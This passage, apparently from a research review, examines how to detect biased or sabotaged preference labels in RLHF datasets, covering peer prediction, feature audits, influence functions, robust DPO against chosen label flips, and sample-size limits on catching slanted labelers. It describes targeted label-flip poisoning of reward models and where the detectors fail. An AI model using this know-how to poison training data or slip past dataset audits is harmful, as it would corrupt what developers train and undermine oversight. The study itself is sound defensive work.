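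People have not always chosen the honest equilibrium in experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews one in which workers on Mechanical Turk repeatedly played a peer prediction game and could see what each combination of answers paid. They quickly began to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid more. According to the review, people with no incentive to be truthful often told the truth anyway, so the payments made people less truthful. The experiment used a simplified version of the method, and newer designs try to make this kind of coordination unprofitable. But labelers with access to the same chatbot can coordinate without communicating.

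### Conditioning on a chatbot's answers

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by having the client ask a chatbot the same questions. The client groups the questions by the chatbot's answer and calculates correlated agreement separately within each group:

$$S=\sum_z P(z)\Big[P(\text{match on the same question}\mid z)-P(\text{match on different questions}\mid z)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the chatbot's answer and $P(z)$ is how often it gives that answer. Labelers are rewarded only for information that the chatbot's answers don't already contain. Suppose the chatbot prefers A on 100 pairs, and careful labelers all prefer A on 80 of these and B on 20. Two careful labelers agree on every pair, and their answers to two randomly chosen pairs match 68% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A labeler who copies the chatbot always answers A, which matches a careful labeler's answer 80% of the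 time whether they are judging the same pair or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

The researchers can guarantee that no form of cheating benefits a labeler only under strong assumptions. Once the client knows its own chatbot's answers, the answers that cheaters obtain must reveal almost nothing more about the truth or about each other. This condition generally failed when the researchers tested it with five language models. Even separate answers from the same model remained correlated.

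A weaker assumption is enough to discourage simpler cheating, in which a labeler works honestly on some questions and guesses or copies on the rest. The assumption is that, after accounting for the client's chatbot answers, two honest labels are more closely related than an honest label and a cheater's, or two cheaters' labels. This mostly held when the client and the cheaters used the same model. The check offers no protection against someone who reads carefully and then deliberately misreports, as a political saboteur would.

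The researchers tested the method on ratings of 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 preference pairs. They replaced some real labelers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Each result below is the probability that a real labeler scores higher than a simulated cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Data | Raw agreement | Agreement on answers that differ from the chatbot's | Dawid-Skene | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement conditioned on the chatbot |
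|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference pairs | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning on the chatbot's answers made a large difference on preference pairs but little difference on the other tasks. The new method was also more dependable. In the worst tenth of trials on preference pairs, it scored 0.77 or lower, while the other methods scored 0.45 or lower, so they ranked cheaters above real labelers more often than not. Chatbot answers to half the questions were usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

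Dawid and Skene's method can still do better when few labelers cheat or when the cheaters all use different chatbots, because the cheaters' answers then stand out from everyone else's. The simulation also treated every original labeler as honest, though some may have cheated. The five language models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old by 2026 standards. If newer chatbots match human preferences more closely, careful labelers will have less to add, and their scores will be harder to tell from those of people who copy chatbots.

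### The cost to an honest minority

Agreement, Dawid and Skene's model and peer prediction all judge labelers by comparing them with others, so an unusual opinion can look like bad work. For example, a project might consist entirely of pairs like the rent control one, with the answers in each pair shown in random order. Suppose 70% of labelers always prefer the balanced answer and 30% always prefer the direct one. A labeler in the majority then has an average kappa of 0.4 with the other labelers, and one in the minority has −0.4. Someone who tosses a coin scores zero, so a client who removes the lowest scorers will remove the honest minority before the coin-tosser. Correlated agreement gives the same ranking. Dawid and Skene's model may treat the minority as reliably wrong and count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

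Few real projects are this divided, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of the effect in real data. Of the 22 datasets the researchers considered, only two still included the work of known spammers. One contained safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked everyone by average kappa and by two other methods, MACE and CrowdTruth. MACE resembles Dawid and Skene's model but estimates how often each person ignores the question. CrowdTruth measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items.

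On the worker survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody, which is right about 81% of the time because most workers are honest. On the safety ratings, kappa and MACE improved on that baseline, but their accuracy peaked when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of labelers. Removing more than about 5% of labelers moved the average ratings further from those of the honest labelers, whichever method was used. CrowdTruth narrowed the range of opinion the most.

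The filters failed partly because they flag erratic people. Most of the real spammers gave a mix of answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers, most methods were far better at finding those who clicked at random than those who always gave the most common answer. However, earlier quality checks had decided who counted as a spammer, so some of the "spammers" who looked ordinary may have been honest people who failed a check.

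A client that wants a range of views can decide not to filter labelers by agreement. Coyne notes that Anthropic's researchers did this in their 2022 project. They banned a small number of people whose work was very poor, and otherwise chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more intensively checked one.

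Another option is to let different groups have different correct answers. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extended MACE to estimate a separate true label for each group of labelers, such as liberals and conservatives. Their main simulation split 150 labelers into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, and each of 500 items received five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, five existing methods, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's, got more of the minority's true labels wrong. The new model recovered most of the minority's true labels without losing much accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of each labeler's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

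The simulation suited the model because everyone in a group shared the same opinions and careless labelers answered at random. To use the model, a client has to know which groups matter and who belongs to them. The model also cannot distinguish insincere labels from sincere ones, so if the members of a group agreed to misreport in the same direction, it would record their labels as the group's real opinion.

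## Can bias or tampering be found in a finished dataset?

Agreement scores, confusion matrices and repeated items all depend on knowing who gave each label. Someone who downloads a public preference dataset often gets only the prompts, the pairs of answers and the winners. Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset, with about 160,800 pairs, is one example. An auditor can't compare labelers without knowing who they are, but can still work out which qualities make an answer more likely to win, trace a bias to particular pairs, or train a model so that bad labels do less damage.

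### Measuring a list of suspected biases

The simplest approach is to list qualities that a text might have and measure how much each one adds to a reward model's score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities the dataset's designers wanted to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were qualities a model might learn by accident. The researchers then took scores from a public reward model that had trained on the dataset and fitted the equation

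$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in pair $i$ have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The number $\beta_\tau$, which the researchers call the feature imprint, is how many points $\tau$ adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

A reward model can have preferences that it learned from other data, so the researchers compared it with an earlier version that had not trained on HH-RLHF. Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model came to reward harmlessness and rewarded eloquence less. But the method measures only the features on the auditor's list, so it would miss a preference for answers opposing rent control unless the auditor had listed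 it.

The study also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the trained reward model gives the rejected text the higher score. This was 26%, down from 43% before training. The calculation covers all 160,800 pairs, although the paper's abstract presents the 26% as a figure for parts of the dataset where language models disagreed with the human labels. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo did tend to disagree with the same labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo preferred one text, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked in line with the label both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked against the label both times.

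The 26% can include honest disagreement, so it doesn't estimate how many labels are bad. For example, if 70% of honest labelers prefer the balanced answer on rent control, a perfect reward model will contradict the labels of the other 30%. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell them apart. A label that both models contradict is worth rechecking, though two models can share a bias.

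Part of the resistance may come from the reward model. When another language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The only feature with a statistically significant effect was how positive the text sounded.

### Finding preferences that nobody listed

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need a list of differences to look for. It converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a series of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time, then identifies differences that recur across the dataset. The researchers used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.

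A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example that one of them uses emojis. Another model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its actual values better than chance would. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the choice:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

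Here $z_j$ measures how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Without $\ell$, a preference for long answers could look like a preference for a feature that long answers tend to contain.

The labels are used only in this last step, so an auditor can find out what a model could learn from a dataset before anyone labels it. If both answers in every pair on rent control are neutral, no labeler can use those pairs to push the model toward one side.

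Movva and colleagues found conflicting preferences across seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points, so a developer who mixes the two datasets would be training on opposing preferences about refusal.

These are natural preferences, so there is no answer key for checking the features. The researchers instead compared the features with explanations that some labelers had written for their choices. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The features also achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting labels. The remaining third could reflect a bias that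 32 features are too few to describe.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a language model to compress a dataset's labels into a short list of written principles. Findeis and colleagues tested the method partly on artificial labels generated from known principles, which allowed the results to be checked against those principles. On real data, Movva and colleagues report finding more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this method did, including the LMArena users' dislike of refusals.

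They also tried to correct that dislike of refusals by reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and training a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. Many of the reversed labels were probably sincere, since the users apparently wanted the answer that the other chatbot refused to give. The change therefore replaced their judgment with the developer's, which is reasonable if the developer wants a safe model but not if the dataset is supposed to record what users prefer.

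If a dataset identifies its labelers, the same regression can estimate a separate effect for each person. In Community Alignment, a collection of value-related conversations, labelers preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a political preference is widespread or comes from a few people, though the researchers didn't try this.

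### Tracing a bias to particular pairs

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this to reward models. The auditor first collects a small set of pairs with trusted labels, and then gives each training pair $d_i$ the score

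$$I(d_i)=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d_i)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla\ell(d_i)$, is the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the model's weights. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction, so multiplying the gradient by $-H^{-1}$ estimates how the weights would change if the pair had more influence in training. The first term converts that change into a change in the loss on the trusted pairs. A positive score means that giving the pair more influence would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels, so the pair is suspect.

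To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and planted a different bias in each of two copies. In one they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in the other 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The trusted set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was also short. The trusted set for sycophancy had 171 pairs in which the better answer was helpful and objective.

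The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, which is 0.5 by chance. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods, such as measuring how far a pair lies from the trusted ones, reached about 0.6. GPT-4o, which judged which answer was more helpful, came closer to the influence scores, but at the same rate of false alarms they still beat it by 5.3% on length and 14.8% on sycophancy.

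An AUC of 0.80 still implies many false alarms. If the scores of flipped and unflipped pairs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the length flips would mean flagging about 36% of the unflipped pairs. The auditor would flag roughly 790 flipped pairs and 5,100 unflipped ones. To catch the same share of sycophancy flips, the auditor would flag about 500 flipped pairs and 7,500 unflipped ones. Deleting every flagged pair would therefore remove far more unflipped pairs than flipped ones, but reviewers can use the scores to decide which pairs to check first.

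The researchers also tried the method on HH-RLHF without planting anything. People reviewed the 100 pairs with the most suspicious scores for length bias and judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random 100 pairs, they judged 13 mislabeled, 69 correct and 18 ties. A reviewer would therefore find between three and four times as many errors in the top 100 as in a random 100, but a developer who deleted the top 100 without review would lose 38 correct labels. Errors would probably be less common further down the list.

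Computing these scores exactly is impractical for a large model. Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the scoring another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for an earlier method. An auditor could keep the compressed gradients, so checking a second suspicion would require processing little more than a new trusted set.

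Building the trusted set is harder. As few as 50 pairs were enough in the experiments, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. Someone also has to decide which labels to trust. If an auditor always marks the balanced answer on rent control as better, the method will flag labelers who honestly preferred a direct one, and if the auditor always favors the direct answer, it will flag those who preferred the balanced one. On political questions, the scores therefore partly reflect the auditor's own view.

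### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's internal activity can show what it responds to before it reduces an answer to a single number. Shi and colleagues, who used this activity to choose which safety labels to flip, also used it to clean data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a reward model, giving 16,384 features, and compared how active each feature was in chosen and rejected answers:

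$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

The totals for feature $i$ are $h_i^+$ in chosen answers and $h_i^-$ in rejected ones. The constant $C$ prevents a rarely active feature from getting an extreme score. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. The most strongly contrasting feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

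The researchers next scored each pair by how much more safety-related activity the chosen answer produced than the rejected one. A low score suggests that the chosen answer is the less safe one. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of about 102,000 pairs raised the safety accuracy of a one-billion-parameter reward model from 92.3% to 94.2%, and of a three-billion-parameter model from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing 10% gave smaller gains. The researchers suggest that heavier filtering discards rare borderline cases that the model learns from.

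These improvements are small. Removing random pairs gave the smaller model accuracies from 91.2% to 93.0%, so part of its gain could be luck. The researchers didn't report how many of the roughly 4,000 removed labels were wrong.

The experiments with flipped labels show that the features matter for safety, but they don't show that the method can find flips chosen by somebody else. The method could also be circular, because the labels determine whether a feature counts as safe or unsafe. If a saboteur had flipped most of the labels on a narrow subject, a feature specific to that subject could get the wrong sign, and the unflipped labels would then look suspicious.

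*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* extends the idea to the language model itself. It uses a model's internal activity to estimate the feedback pattern the model learned, and compares this with the feedback the model actually received. But an auditor who finds a bias in either kind of model still has to show that it came from the labels, because Christian and colleagues showed that reward models keep some values from pretraining even after identical preference training.

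### How much do filters throw away?

An automatic filter saves the cost of human review, but it can flag many labels that aren't wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. In the random sample that Min and colleagues had people review, 13% of the labels were wrong. If the whole dataset resembles that sample, at least two-thirds of the flagged labels would be correct or ties, even if the tool caught every error.

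*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied a stricter filter to HH-RLHF and a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. It used GPT-4o-mini to select only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%) passed.

Most of the other 88% may not have been labeling errors. In PKU-SafeRLHF, labelers marked the safer of two answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged 82% of the chosen answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, rejected answers were often just less helpful, and 87% of them were safe. These labels may be correct for the question labelers were asked, even though they are poor training data for a developer with a different question.

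### Training methods that tolerate flipped labels

A developer can also keep the bad labels and change the training. The standard correction for random errors assumes that every label has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. It replaces the usual DPO loss $\ell(z)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where $z$ is how strongly the model favours the answer marked as better. On average, the subtracted part cancels the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, random errors on 20% of labels reduced the recorded share for the balanced answer from 70% to 62%. The correction recovers the original figure, since $(0.62-0.2)/0.6=0.7$.

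The same correction makes a consistent slant worse. In the earlier example, where a partisan supplies one label in ten, the recorded share was 55% instead of 50%. A developer who assumes 10% random errors would adjust this to $(0.55-0.1)/0.8$, or about 56%. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the favoured side would then be about twelve times as high as they should be, instead of seven.

Tests that flip labels at random can't expose this weakness. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, describes a method that corrects doubtful labels during training, and its noise experiments flip each pair's label independently with a probability of up to 30%. Other methods rely on a few trustworthy labels. *CleanRM* (2026) combines a large noisy dataset with a small clean one, so someone again has to decide what counts as clean.

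Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence against label flips that an attacker chooses. The defence builds on their earlier result about log-linear models. The size of a flip's effect depends only on how different the two answers are, so a developer can calculate it without knowing whether the label was flipped. The developer assumes that at most $K$ labels are bad and removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would do the most damage. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

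The researchers proved that, whichever $K$ or fewer labels the attacker flips, the training gradient differs from the one on clean data by at most

$$B+\frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $B$ is the error from discarding good data, and $\delta$ is the largest damage that a flip could do among the remaining pairs. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels. It also applies only to log-linear models.

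In the main experiment, the researchers flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 pairs. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured how far each resulting model was from one trained on the original labels, so lower numbers are better. The penalty in the table keeps the model close to its starting point.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the most impact | Flips chosen to reach a particular goal |
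|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing the highest-impact pairs | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Removing them, with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

No method in the table does well in every column. The correction for random errors works best against random flips, but against a targeted attack it leaves the model nearly four times as far off as ordinary DPO does. Removing pairs works extremely well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that the defence removes, but against the targeted attack it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than no defence. Adding the penalty helped, but using the penalty without removing pairs gave most of the same improvement.

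The number of pairs lost with their original labels intact also depends on the attack. The defence always removed 48,000 pairs. About 33,600 of them (70%) still had their original labels when the flips were random, compared with about 27,800 under the targeted attack. If no labels had been flipped, all 48,000 would have had their original labels.

This defence can do more harm than a small attack. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in three smaller datasets, every method with a penalty produced a model two to three times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. A developer would also have to guess $K$. The researchers chose it by comparing each result with a model trained on clean labels, which a real developer wouldn't have, and even then the chosen value was below the true number of flips in 21 of 36 cases.

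"Clean" here means only that the researchers hadn't altered the labels. The main dataset comes from Reddit, so any bias among Reddit users counts as correct, and the defence should preserve it.

### Why a pattern doesn't reveal intent

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower than others. The labelers seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, and 75% of the labelers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An auditor looking for political manipulation might still take the pattern as evidence of a campaign against environmentalism. The pattern can also do harm that nobody intended, because a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant.

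The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF could mislead an auditor in a similar way. In one pair, a user asks how to hide a license plate to get free petrol. The chosen answer helps and the rejected one doesn't, which looks like a label flip, but a mistake or a confusing question could have produced the same label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises another possibility, that changes in a labeler's state during the work tilt the labels systematically. The labels would then slant in a consistent direction, but only at times, even though the labeler's opinions stay the same.

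A suspicious pattern in a dataset is weak evidence of sabotage because innocent causes often produce similar patterns. Suppose one project in 50 has a saboteur, a saboteur's work leaves a visible pattern 80% of the time, and innocent causes leave a similar pattern in 20% of the other projects. Then about 7.5% of the projects with such a pattern have a saboteur. Knowing who gave each label would help if it showed that the pattern came from two of 40 labelers, but those two might sincerely hold an unusual view.

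A developer doesn't always need to know whether labelers skewed the data on purpose. Movva and colleagues reversed the LMArena labels because of their effect on safety, without accusing the users of wrongdoing. But removing a labeler for dishonesty requires evidence about how that person worked, which a file of prompts, answers and winners doesn't contain.

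## Why does a small, systematic slant escape detection?

A labeler who tilts the political labels by a few points can escape notice even if the client has the records that public datasets usually lack: every label, the name of the person who gave it, and a list of the pairs that set a left-leaning answer against a right-leaning one. Most labelers judge too few political pairs for the tilt to be distinguished from chance. If the whole pool shares the tilt, even millions of labels won't reveal it.

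### How many labels does it take to catch one person?

If honest labelers choose the left-leaning answer on 50% of political pairs, a labeler who always chooses it on one pair in ten and judges the rest honestly would choose it on 55%.

Even an honest labeler will rarely choose the left-leaning response in exactly 50% of pairs. Over $n$ pairs, the share varies by chance with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 pairs. More than a third of honest labelers would end up at least 5 points from 50%, so 55 left-leaning choices out of 100 are weak evidence of a slant.

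A test at 5% significance flags an honest labeler 5% of the time. To get that rate, the client flags anyone whose share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50% in either direction. The client also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of flagging the suspect, and for that 55% has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. The 5-point slant must therefore equal 2.8 standard deviations:

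$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{0.05^2}=784$$

The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two equally likely options. Because the formula divides by the square of the slant, detecting a slant half as large takes four times as many pairs, or 3,136.

Measurements on real data show a similar range. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) calculated how many essays it takes to show that an AI grader is consistently too harsh or too generous. On one dataset, five essays were usually enough, and that was the smallest number tried. On another, where the bias was weak compared with the variation between essays, it took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) derived the same inverse-square rule for audits that look for bias in a model's internal activity. An audit that is too small can miss a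 real bias, so a negative result from it doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

The figure of 784 is optimistic because it assumes the client has sorted the pairs correctly. If the client mistakes the left-leaning answer for the right-leaning one in a tenth of the pairs, the suspect's recorded share falls to 54% and the test needs 1,225 pairs. The calculation also assumes that the suspect's slant is constant, that one choice doesn't influence the next, and that the honest share for these pairs is 50%.

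### What changes when the client screens 10,000 people?

Few clients start with a single suspect. If a client tests 10,000 labelers at 5% significance and 100 of them have the 5-point slant, the test will flag about 80 of those 100 and about 495 honest labelers, so roughly six in seven of the people flagged will be innocent.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each honest labeler then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being flagged, and the chance of flagging any honest labeler is at most 5%. The threshold rises from 1.96 to about 4.56 standard deviations, and the number of political pairs needed per labeler rises to $(4.56+0.84)^2\times 100$, or about 2,900.

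If 5% of the work is political, a labeler has to label about 58,000 items to supply those pairs, which takes more than a year at 1,000 labels a week. In a six-week contract of the kind Lambert describes, the labeler would judge about 300 political pairs, and the client would have a 0.2% chance of catching the slant.

A client could accept more false alarms. Hospital audits face a similar problem, and *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes a common practice of reserving the most serious warning for results outside a 0.2% limit. Using that limit would cut the requirement to about 1,550 pairs but flag around 20 honest labelers in 10,000. The client could instead flag people at 5% and retest only those. Most labelers would then avoid the longer test, but those flagged would still have to label about 3,000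 political pairs over the two rounds, and a fifth of the slanted labelers would pass the first round.

Honest labelers also differ from one another, which the calculation so far has ignored. Pavlou and colleagues call the excess variation overdispersion, and warn that a test that ignores it will flag too many units. Suppose honest labelers' true shares vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The Bonferroni test then needs about 30,000 political pairs per person instead of 2,900. If the standard deviation is above 1.1 points, no number of pairs is enough for 80% power, because a true share of 55% is no longer unusual enough among honest labelers.

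The choice of model matters in practice too. When Pavlou and colleagues applied several methods to 41 hospitals that perform heart surgery, they found three outliers in total, but only one that every method identified. Wider limits protect honest people but treat some systematic differences as normal. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found signs of such differences among Dutch intensive care units that had passed this kind of test.

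General accuracy checks can miss the suspect's slant because it changes only one label in 400, well within the error rate that a 97% accuracy target allows. In a simulated drug trial in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a labeler who made random errors produced an estimated effect of 0.62, somewhat too close to zero. Two labelers with higher overall accuracy distorted the estimate more, to 0.37 and 1.43, because each missed side effects mainly in one group of patients.

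### What if the whole pool leans the same way?

One undetected labeler in 10,000 hardly matters to the model. A 5-point slant in one ten-thousandth of the labels moves the overall share of left-leaning answers from 50% to 50.0005%. Small slants are dangerous when many labelers have them. If 10,000 people each label 300 political pairs, the client can use the resulting three million labels to measure the pool's share of left-leaning answers to within about 0.06 points. But even if that share is 55%, the client can't be sure the pool is slanted, because it doesn't know whether a fair pool would have chosen the left-leaning answer 50% of the time.

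The Bradley-Terry model shows why. Let $q$ be how much better the left-leaning answer is, $b$ the lean that everyone in the pool shares, and $d_i$ the difference between labeler $i$ and the rest of the pool. Then

$$P(\text{labeler } i \text{ chooses left})=\sigma(q+b+d_i)$$

A typical share of 55% means that $q+b=0.20$. This could be because the left-leaning answers are slightly better and the labelers are fair ($q=0.20$, $b=0$), or because the answers are equally good and the labelers are biased ($q=0$, $b=0.20$). Every label has the same probability under both explanations, so no statistical test on the labels can distinguish them. Comparing labelers with each other reveals only $d_i$.

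*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. It studies the core method behind Community Notes, in which volunteers on the social network X rate fact-checking notes. The method models a rating as the note's quality plus the reviewer's ideology times the note's political leaning, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right. In the paper's example, three reviewers rate a left-leaning note A (leaning −1) and a right-leaning note B (leaning +1).

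| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' ideologies | −0.5, 0, 2 | −1.5, −1, 1 |
| Quality of note A | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratings of note A | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 |
| Ratings of note B | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

Both explanations give the same ratings, but A is the better note in the first and B is the better note in the second. The explanations differ only in which reviewer counts as neutral. The researchers proved that such a reversal exists for any two notes with different leanings, so every method that uses only ratings depends on a choice of neutral point, even if its designers don't realise they made one.

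Under the assumptions in Gamba and colleagues' paper, the Community Notes method sets its neutral point between true neutrality and the average reviewer's position. In simulations with one common setting, that point fell about halfway between the two when the reviewer pool leaned mildly to one side. The method is therefore guaranteed to rank notes correctly only if the average reviewer is neutral. The researchers did not test this result on real Community Notes data, and they left out the platform's additional filters.

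Methods such as Dawid and Skene's, which estimate labelers' error rates without known answers, avoid the ambiguity by assumption. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative labelers can be enough to recover the error rates on a two-answer question. The calculation relies on how labelers' answers vary together:

$$C_{jk}=\mu(1-\mu)\,\delta_j\,\delta_k$$

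Here $\mu$ is the share of items whose true answer is "yes", and $\delta_j$ is how much more often labeler $j$ answers "yes" when the true answer is "yes" than when it is "no". Reversing the sign of every $\delta$ leaves $C_{jk}$ unchanged. Three people who are right 90% of the time therefore produce the same data as three people who are wrong 90% of the time when every true answer is reversed, and the analyst has to decide which case applies. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) makes the usual assumption that people's labels must be "biased toward the truth". This is reasonable for spotting spam, but on contested political pairs it assumes the answer to the client's question.

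### Why can more checking make things worse?

A client that is unsure about a label will often ask others to check it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, modelled what happens when the checkers share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose unbiased checkers approve a correct label 73% of the time, and biased checkers approve a wrong label just as often when it favours the longer answer. A client that is 70% sure of a label and treats the checks as independent evidence will become 99% sure if seven of ten checkers approve it. If the label is wrong but matches the checkers' bias, further checks will make the client even more confident in it.

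A client that allows for a 30% chance of shared bias does better, but its confidence levels off at about 84% no matter how many people it asks. To become more confident, it needs a judgment that the bias affects differently, perhaps from somebody who sees both answers cut to the same length. In the researchers' simulations, tracking possible links between correctness and bias, rather than tracking each separately, reduced the total cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%. The simulations gave the client the strength of each bias, which a real client would have to estimate.

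Stressful working conditions could also push many labelers' judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that averaging their labels would not remove such a shift, even if the labelers never influenced one another. The paper has no new data to test this.

Labelers who coordinate can also look more reliable than honest ones. Suppose two labelers always choose the left-leaning answer on the same tenth of political pairs and judge the rest honestly. If two honest labelers would agree on half of the political pairs, these two will agree on 55%, so a client that rewards agreement will favor them. Unusually high agreement between two people could be a clue, but a client would need hundreds of political pairs that both had labeled, and two honest people with similar politics might agree just as often.

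The weakness affects any scheme that judges labelers only by each other's answers. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) proved that methods for separating informed from uninformed workers without gold questions can lead to a stable outcome in which everyone gives uninformative answers that the others can predict, instead of reporting what they know. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that peer prediction has this problem whenever people can coordinate on something easy to see. An answer's political leaning is easy to see and often takes less effort to judge than its quality.

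Gao and colleagues compared peer prediction with a simpler scheme, in which a trusted evaluator checks a random sample of a person's work and the person is paid for the rest regardless of its quality. The simpler scheme gave stronger guarantees of honesty, with fewer trusted checks, than a large class of peer prediction methods. But it requires an evaluator the client can trust to be unbiased, and for contested political pairs such a person may not exist.

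### Can the model's own answers create the slant?

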